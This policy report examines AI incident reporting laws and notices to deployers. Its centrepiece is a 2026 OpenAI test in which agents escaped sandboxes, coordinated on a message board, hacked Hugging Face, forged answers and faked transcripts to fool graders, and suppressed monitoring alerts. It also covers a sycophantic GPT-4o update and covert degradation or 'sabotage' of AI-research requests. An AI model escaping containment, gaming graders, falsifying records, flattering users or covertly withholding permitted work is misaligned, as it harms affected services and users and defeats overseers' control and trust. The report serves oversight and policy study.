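The bill probably wouldn't apply to the hiring tool, because a recruiter is not usually a licensed professional advising a client. Colorado's exception for indemnity clauses is a much smaller version of the same bargain, but it does apply to hiring. It affects only which company finally pays, so the applicant keeps their claim.

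The RISE Act does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

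## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and who had to be told

Colorado's law and most of the EU's documentation rules concern products that customers already use, but the July 2026 break-in came from a test inside OpenAI. The company's AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share models and datasets. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, but no law clearly required it to report them.

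### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents being tested worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself.

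OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May, when agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. By 26 May they had also exploited a weakness in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

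On 10 July one agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers, collect internal login details and download four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

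Most of these agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents had worked out how to forge the required answer, but wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

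### Who learned of it, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to an ExploitGym run. They advised that nobody needed to stop it |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's security staff found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI told JFrog about the weakness |
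| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public about an intrusion it had detected that week, and said it had informed law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners |
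| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues published theirs |

On 17 July OpenAI was still treating itself as a possible victim. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, or did not understand what it meant. A duty to report to a regulator would not have helped here, because the information had not reached the people who would have filed the report.

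Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts, and it promised to contact any affected customers directly. Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face's staff also tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A security team would want to know before an emergency that a model might block such requests.

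OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services. Its first public account and July updates (OpenAI, 2026) describe contacts with Hugging Face, with the maker of the package store and with the owners of affected services. They don't mention any direct notice to companies building on GPT-5.6 Sol, though those companies could read the public post. If the loan assistant ran on that model, the assistant's maker would have had no obvious reason to switch it off, since the version on sale had safeguards that the test version lacked. But the maker might have wanted to check what the assistant does when it can't complete a task and has access to a shared file store.

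### What METR and Redwood could examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They worked with about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data.

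The investigators got better evidence on their return visits. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. For the last visit, it ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set. The investigators then took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to its author. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

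They could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Several subjects were out of scope:

- the message boards in May
- the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July
- the extent of the security damage
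- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it offers very little evidence of what OpenAI knew or whether it should have acted sooner. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI should have warned others needs to know both.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, partly because OpenAI could refuse to invite the investigators again. The comment fairly describes who held the power, but Wijk and colleagues disclosed the terms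 and published findings unflattering to OpenAI.

Many transcripts were missing small pieces, and at least 96 contained actions that agents had faked, mostly as small experiments. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and because it had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

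### Anthropic's disclosure

Other developers soon found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems.

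The Anthropic incidents suggest that one company's account can lead others to examine their own tests. They also show a weakness of voluntary disclosure, because the three companies had an interest in knowing immediately, whether or not the subject was in the news.

### Which laws applied

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Did it apply to the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
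| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state, where an agency called DIGIT monitors incidents | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nothing before 2027 | – | – | No, it takes effect at the start of 2027 |
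| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Disputed, but OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company considers material to investors | Four business days | Investors and the public | Only to a public company that considered the effect on it material |
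| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Varies by state | The people affected and sometimes regulators | Depends on what was in the datasets and on the state |

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Most of the threshold depends on serious harm. The state's AI law, SB 53, covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The break-in fell far short of the level for catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

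One category in SB 53 came closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Agents also faked parts of their transcripts. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was always to fool an automated grader rather than people. The officials' reading is defensible, but I don't think it is the only possible one.

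The law may not be producing many reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for violations, but that penalty doesn't apply when a company fails to report an event the law doesn't cover.

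**New York and Illinois.** The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's duties will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and describes the Illinois law as similar. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could find a problem that staff had seen but not understood, like the message board in May, but perhaps only months later.

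An earlier version of New York's bill would have covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the state senator who wrote it said this could include events that had not yet caused harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Under that wording, a repeat of the break-in would probably have to be reported in New York even if California still considered it too minor.

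**The EU.** Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers contest the Act's reach. Applying the Act is difficult partly because it mainly governs models on the EU market, and an unreleased model powered most of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which makes the case for reporting stronger than if only a research model had been involved.

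OpenAI's reporting to the EU has been uneven. It notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, and by 7 September the European Commission had also received an incident report from it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). At the time, the Commission was investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). According to Euractiv, the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

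In October, two months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

**Notice to deployers.** None of the AI laws in the table clearly requires a developer to tell system builders or deployers about an incident. Incident reports under California's law go to a state office, which will publish only anonymised summaries. Data-breach law comes closest to imposing a duty to warn business customers. Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code requires a company that holds personal information owned by another business to tell that business immediately after discovering a breach. If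 a bank had stored applicants' records on Hugging Face and the agents had taken them, Hugging Face might have had to tell the bank, but OpenAI would have had no such duty to the banks using its model.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older and broader law than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards, which would breach the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, and asks the court to treat this as a public nuisance.

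The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The orders could matter more to OpenAI than this penalty, which would matter little unless the court counted a very large number of violations.

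Much of the dispute concerns disclosure. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's charge that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

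OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI's own report supports the allegation that it missed warning signs, since it shows that staff saw forbidden internet access in late May and let a suspicious test continue on 27 June. That doesn't prove that OpenAI misled anyone. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 doesn't prove a breach of a reporting law either, because many of the incidents may have fallen below every threshold. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's report says it learned from its own alert on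 19 July and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day. The case is at an early stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations in court.

### What a better reporting system would include

Wei and Heim's 2025 framework is useful for seeing what the existing laws leave out. It describes a reporting system by seven choices:

- its policy goal
- who submits reports and who receives them
- which types of incident it covers
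- whether harm must already have happened
- whether reporting is mandatory and how the authorities enforce it
- whether reporters can remain anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

California's law is weakest on the fourth choice, because it excludes most near misses. The EU's rules are weaker on the last. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the Oxford research centre, points out that the EU doesn't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with others. The brief makes seven recommendations, which would have had different effects on the July events:

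| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An authority might have heard about the agents' internet access in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The rules would have applied although the agents were not working for customers |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Investigators could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and response |
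| Make it easier to attribute agents' actions | Hugging Face might have known before 20 July whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators might have had more complete transcripts, with a time for each action |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting in May |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would have checked its repairs, and other developers might have fixed the same weaknesses |

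The first two recommendations would have made the most difference if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing. Under California's 15-day limit, a report of what staff saw in late May would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. A report of the 27 June alert would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 30 June.

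An early report could have stopped the attack only if the authority had staff who understood it, and either the power to make OpenAI act or enough influence to persuade it. But the break-in depended on agents getting around the same package store they had misused for weeks, so the authority would have had something specific to ask about.

None of the seven recommendations directly gives deployers a right to be notified. Matias and Zhang come closer by arguing that incident reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain, because a company that releases a model's weights can't see what happens on other people's machines. Deployers would then send reports as well as receive them.

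Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence: the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. They call the law a critical first step, but want the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The July events show why this matters, because a state that first hears of an event from the company's blog has little to check the company's account against.

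### Objections to wider reporting

An agency that received a report of every attempted shortcut in every test could get too many to spot the important ones. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control seems manageable, but a broader definition of a near miss could produce far more reports. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and at least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

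A workable rule would count events rather than agents, and require a report only when a model had crossed a boundary, for example by reaching the internet or disabling a monitor. Developers could file a short form for near misses and a full report for serious incidents. Singer and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early. As Matias and Zhang point out, there are also no agreed standards for AI incidents, so one company might count 80 incidents where another would count 20.

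Companies may disclose less if prosecutors can use what they disclose. Boone reports that the complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer might then advise another company to publish less. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting.

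Aviation has a safe harbour for reporting violations. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not impose a penalty. This safe harbour mainly protects individuals, who often have little to gain from the violation. An AI developer may gain a great deal by running a risky test quickly, so a safe harbour for developers should be narrower.

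A safe harbour could bar regulators from fining a developer on the basis of a report it made promptly and in full. It should not cover recklessness, false public statements or incidents the company first tried to hide, and it should leave victims such as Hugging Face free to sue. Such a rule might have encouraged OpenAI to report in May, but only if the staff who saw the message board had realised it was worth reporting. It would protect OpenAI less against California's current claims, which concern what the company told the public.

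A report that explains how agents escaped could help someone else do the same. OpenAI and Hugging Face handled this risk fairly well after the July break-in. OpenAI told JFrog privately about the weaknesses in Artifactory, and published its detailed account more than a month after the break-in. Hugging Face did not describe the two flaws that had let the agents in until it had fixed them.

Early notices also contain mistakes, which is a reason to keep them short. OpenAI's post on 21 July called the main model a "pre-release model", but a week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. The July 21 post also said that the agents had gone after test solutions, while Wijk and colleagues later found that they were mainly trying to understand the grading. Neither correction would have changed the advice to Hugging Face's users to replace their access tokens. A notice to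 deployers could be just as brief, naming the model, what it did and which features to restrict until the developer knows more.

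## Faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Few customers will face a break-in by AI agents, but all of them depend on models and servers that the developer keeps changing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each made changes that worsened their models' answers. Customers noticed but couldn't find the cause. Faults like these rarely meet the legal thresholds for reporting an incident, so customers mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

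### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of the GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

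The company had tested the update in four ways:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
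| Hands-on use by expert staff | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave good scores more weight than a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem in training.

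By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update. The company admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

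The promise about limitations would not have led to a warning about sycophancy in April, because OpenAI hadn't measured sycophancy. But OpenAI knew that it had started rewarding the model for users' approval and that some testers had doubts. Telling customers either fact would have given them something to look for.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's trouble that summer came from its servers rather than from a new model. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped:

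| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | The model sometimes chose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests |

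The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. After one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

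The events behind the token-selection bug began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to steps that used different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens as most likely. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Whether the shortcut failed depended on things like how many requests a server was handling together, so a customer who repeated a request to investigate a bad answer might have got a good one.

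Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group before wider release. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which keeps its score up. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect that day's routing change.

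Users had started complaining in early August. The earliest notice in these accounts, from late August, was about a different model, Opus 4.1. IsDown's copy of that Anthropic status notice, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), gives the fault's start and end times. On 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 routing bug began and several days after it was fixed, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) gave the bug's dates and put the affected requests at "a small percentage". Anthropic did not disclose that the share had reached 16% until it published its full account on 17 September.

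### Why customers couldn't find the cause

Suppose the loan assistant runs on Sonnet 4 and starts making more mistakes on 29 August. The software company can rule out its own changes, but it can't see whether other customers have the same trouble, which server answered each request, or that Anthropic changed its routing that day. If it asks other customers, some will correctly say that everything is fine for them.

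A developer can compare customers with one another and match changes in a model's behaviour to its own records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much this helps, in a more trivial case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Those figures imply that these users saw about 78 times as many mentions per response as everyone else.

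That led OpenAI to examine the training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality. A customer could have counted the goblins in the answers it received, but it could not see other users' answers or the reward. OpenAI took months to find the cause, and by then it had already started training GPT-5.5.

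Developers still depend on customers to report problems. Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes and odd behaviour helped it isolate the three bugs.

### Fixed versions and regression tests

Many developers let API customers request a fixed version of a model, usually by a dated name such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The customer then keeps the same weights until the developer retires that version. Customers can instead use a general name, which the developer can point at a newer version at any time. Fixing the version protects customers from changes like the GPT-4o update and lets them test a new version before switching.

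It would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's three bugs, because the faults were in the software that ran the models. For those, a deployer needs regression tests, which repeat the same tasks regularly to check that results haven't got worse. But a regression test can easily be too small. Suppose the software company runs 500 old loan applications every day, and that the model normally gets 5% wrong but gets 15% wrong on the faulty servers. (Anthropic didn't publish error rates, so these are invented.)

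| Share of requests on faulty servers | Test requests affected | Expected errors, up from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4 | 25.4 |
| 16% | 80 | 33 |

If errors occur at random, a healthy model would make 33 or more in about one run in 15, so one bad day is weak evidence of a fault. Over five runs, a faulty model would make about 165 errors instead of 125, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. At the starting share of 0.8%, however, the company would need roughly 300,000 test requests to see a clear difference. Sticky routing makes detection even harder, because a whole test run might go to healthy servers.

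Regression tests therefore catch large faults well but rarely catch small ones. Deployers should also rerun them after a repair. Anthropic warned that its fix for token selection could slightly change which tokens the model considers, and that a few customers might need to adjust a setting.

Keeping good logs costs less than running large tests. A deployer that records the time, request ID, settings and responding model for every request can at least act on any notice it receives.

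### 10,000 requests in the worst hour

Now suppose the software company sent 10,000 requests to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's published shares allow a first estimate of how many the routing bug affected, and the answer depends heavily on where the company bought its access:

| Access to Sonnet 4 | Published share | Estimate for 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 1,600 |
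| Anthropic's own service, early August | 0.8% | 80 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 18 |
| Google's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | Probably none |

If each of the 10,000 requests had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, the true number of misrouted requests would probably be between 1,530 and 1,670. Sticky routing makes the estimate less certain. If the requests came from 500 conversations of 20 requests each, and every conversation stayed on one server, the likely range would widen to about 1,280 to 1,920.

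Even this range assumes that the company was a typical customer. The change on 29 August misrouted short requests, so a company that sent only short ones may have been affected more than average. Anthropic also didn't say which hour was the worst, so the company couldn't be sure that the 16% applied to it. The estimate covers only one bug. The corrupted output was also affecting Sonnet 4 that day, and Anthropic didn't say what share of requests it affected.

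A misrouted request didn't necessarily get a wrong answer, either. At the invented error rates used earlier, the company would expect 660 wrong answers instead of the usual 500. It couldn't tell which requests accounted for the extra 160, so it would have to recheck all 10,000 to find them. With a list of the misrouted requests, it could recheck just those 1,600 and expect to find 240 wrong answers, including some that would have been wrong without the misrouting.

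Anthropic could probably have supplied such a list for the routing bug. It knew what share of Claude Code users had a message sent to the wrong kind of server, which suggests that it could connect misrouted requests to accounts. Request IDs would also have been enough, and no one would have had to read a conversation. But Anthropic couldn't reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, so it could have offered at most a period during which answers might have been wrong.

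### What a useful notice would contain

The software company's difficulties suggest what it needed to hear. By 17 September 2025 Anthropic had published much of it:

| Item | What the company could do with it | Published by 17 September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Models, platforms and features affected, and those ruled out | Decide whether the fault concerns it | Yes, with some doubt about the token-selection bug |
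| Exact start and end times, and the share affected in each hour | Pick out the requests at risk | Dates, plus four shares for the routing bug, but no hour-by-hour figures |
| Symptoms, with examples | Recognise bad answers and warn the bank | Yes for corrupted output, but only "degraded" answers for routing |
| IDs of affected requests, or a way to look one up | Recheck 1,600 answers instead of 10,000 | No |
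| Progress of the fix on each platform, and any side effects | Decide when to retest and resume | Yes. The routing fix was still reaching Bedrock |
| What the developer doesn't yet know, and when it will report again | Decide whether to wait or switch models | Partly |

The list of request IDs should go privately to each customer, while the rest can be public. A developer won't have all of this information on the first day, but it should notify customers anyway. In late August, Anthropic could have told customers that it was investigating complaints about Sonnet 4, before it knew the cause. The bank could then have asked its loan officers to double-check the assistant's answers for a week. Some early notices would be false alarms, but an unnecessary week of checking would do a bank less harm than wrong loan decisions it never finds.

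A notice like this would be useful whether or not the fault counted as a "material update" under Colorado's law.

### Notices in 2026

Some notices became more precise in 2026, but customers still waited a long time to learn the causes of difficult faults. In April a bug worsened Claude's structured outputs, a feature that makes answers follow a set format so that other software can read them. According to *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status notices, Anthropic gave the problem's start and end times to the minute and confirmed that requests without the feature were unaffected. A deployer with good logs could therefore have found every request at risk.

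That same month Anthropic explained a longer decline in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes, none of which touched the API:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten delays.
- On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, so it forgot why it was doing things.
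- On 16 April a new instruction told the model to keep its text very short. A broader set of tests later included one that showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. It published its full explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change, compared with 43 days in 2025. It had, however, told users about the lower reasoning setting when it introduced it. Once again, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem at first, and an internal experiment had made the deletion bug harder to find. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which compensated them slightly.

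Developers also changed answers on purpose without always telling the user. In February 2026 OpenAI was sending some requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 when its monitoring flagged a possible cyberattack. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that legitimate requests could be rerouted too, and that only a test version of its command-line tool so far notified users of the switch. A customer in the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) noticed that the model felt slower and different, turned on logging and found the other model's name in the response. Logging the name of the responding model would catch this kind of switch, but it would have missed Anthropic's routing bug, because there the right model was answering from the wrong server.

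In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected work on advanced AI development. Less than seven weeks earlier, the company had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is an average, and the share could be large for a company that builds systems to train AI models.

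Anthropic apologised within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them. Anthropic added that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. That is a real advantage, but hidden safeguards also leave honest customers looking for bugs in their own work. Under the new policy, Anthropic would visibly pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its API would return a reason for each refusal.

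Customers lacked this notice about individual requests in 2025. It is much easier to provide for a deliberate switch, because the developer's software identifies the request as it switches it. After an accidental fault, the developer has to discover the fault and then search its records for the affected requests.

Notices about individual requests also don't cover limits that a developer builds into the model itself. In November a former contractor for Anthropic complained that Claude models sabotaged machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when it serves them, but that it had limited some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. Nothing changes on the server when such a limit takes effect, so there is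 no event to report to the customer. The developer has to describe the limit in the model's documentation, in enough detail for customers to know which tasks to give to another model.

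## Passing on reports of model flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI discovered most of those faults themselves or through customers' complaints, and each had only its own customers to tell. Reports of security flaws are harder to pass on, because an outside researcher may find a flaw first and it may affect several developers' models. Competing developers then have to be told, as well as companies like the bank. The software industry has worked on this problem for decades, but AI companies have adopted only part of its solution.

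### How software vulnerabilities reach users

Security specialists call the standard method coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, trace its development over three decades. A typical case goes like this:

1. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward (a "bug bounty").
2. The maker reproduces the problem and works on a fix. If several companies are affected, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together.
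3. An authorised organisation gives the vulnerability a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem by the same name.
4. The maker releases the fix and publishes a notice listing the affected versions.
5. Other companies check their software against the published notices and install the fix.

Much of the last step is automatic. Tools such as npm audit and Dependabot compare the components in a program with lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the programmers, as Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. A software company that uses these tools doesn't have to follow security news to learn that one of its 400 components has a vulnerability.

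The prospect of publication also pressures the maker. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure by outsiders improved security and greatly sped up the release of patches.

### Where AI models differ

A model's flaw may appear in only some attempts, whereas an ordinary software bug can usually be reproduced either every time on a given version or not at all. Suppose hidden text in an uploaded document makes the loan assistant reveal another applicant's details in 5% of attempts. If the developer tries the attack ten times, there is about a 60% chance that every attempt will fail, and the developer may then dismiss the report. A useful report therefore has to include how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded.

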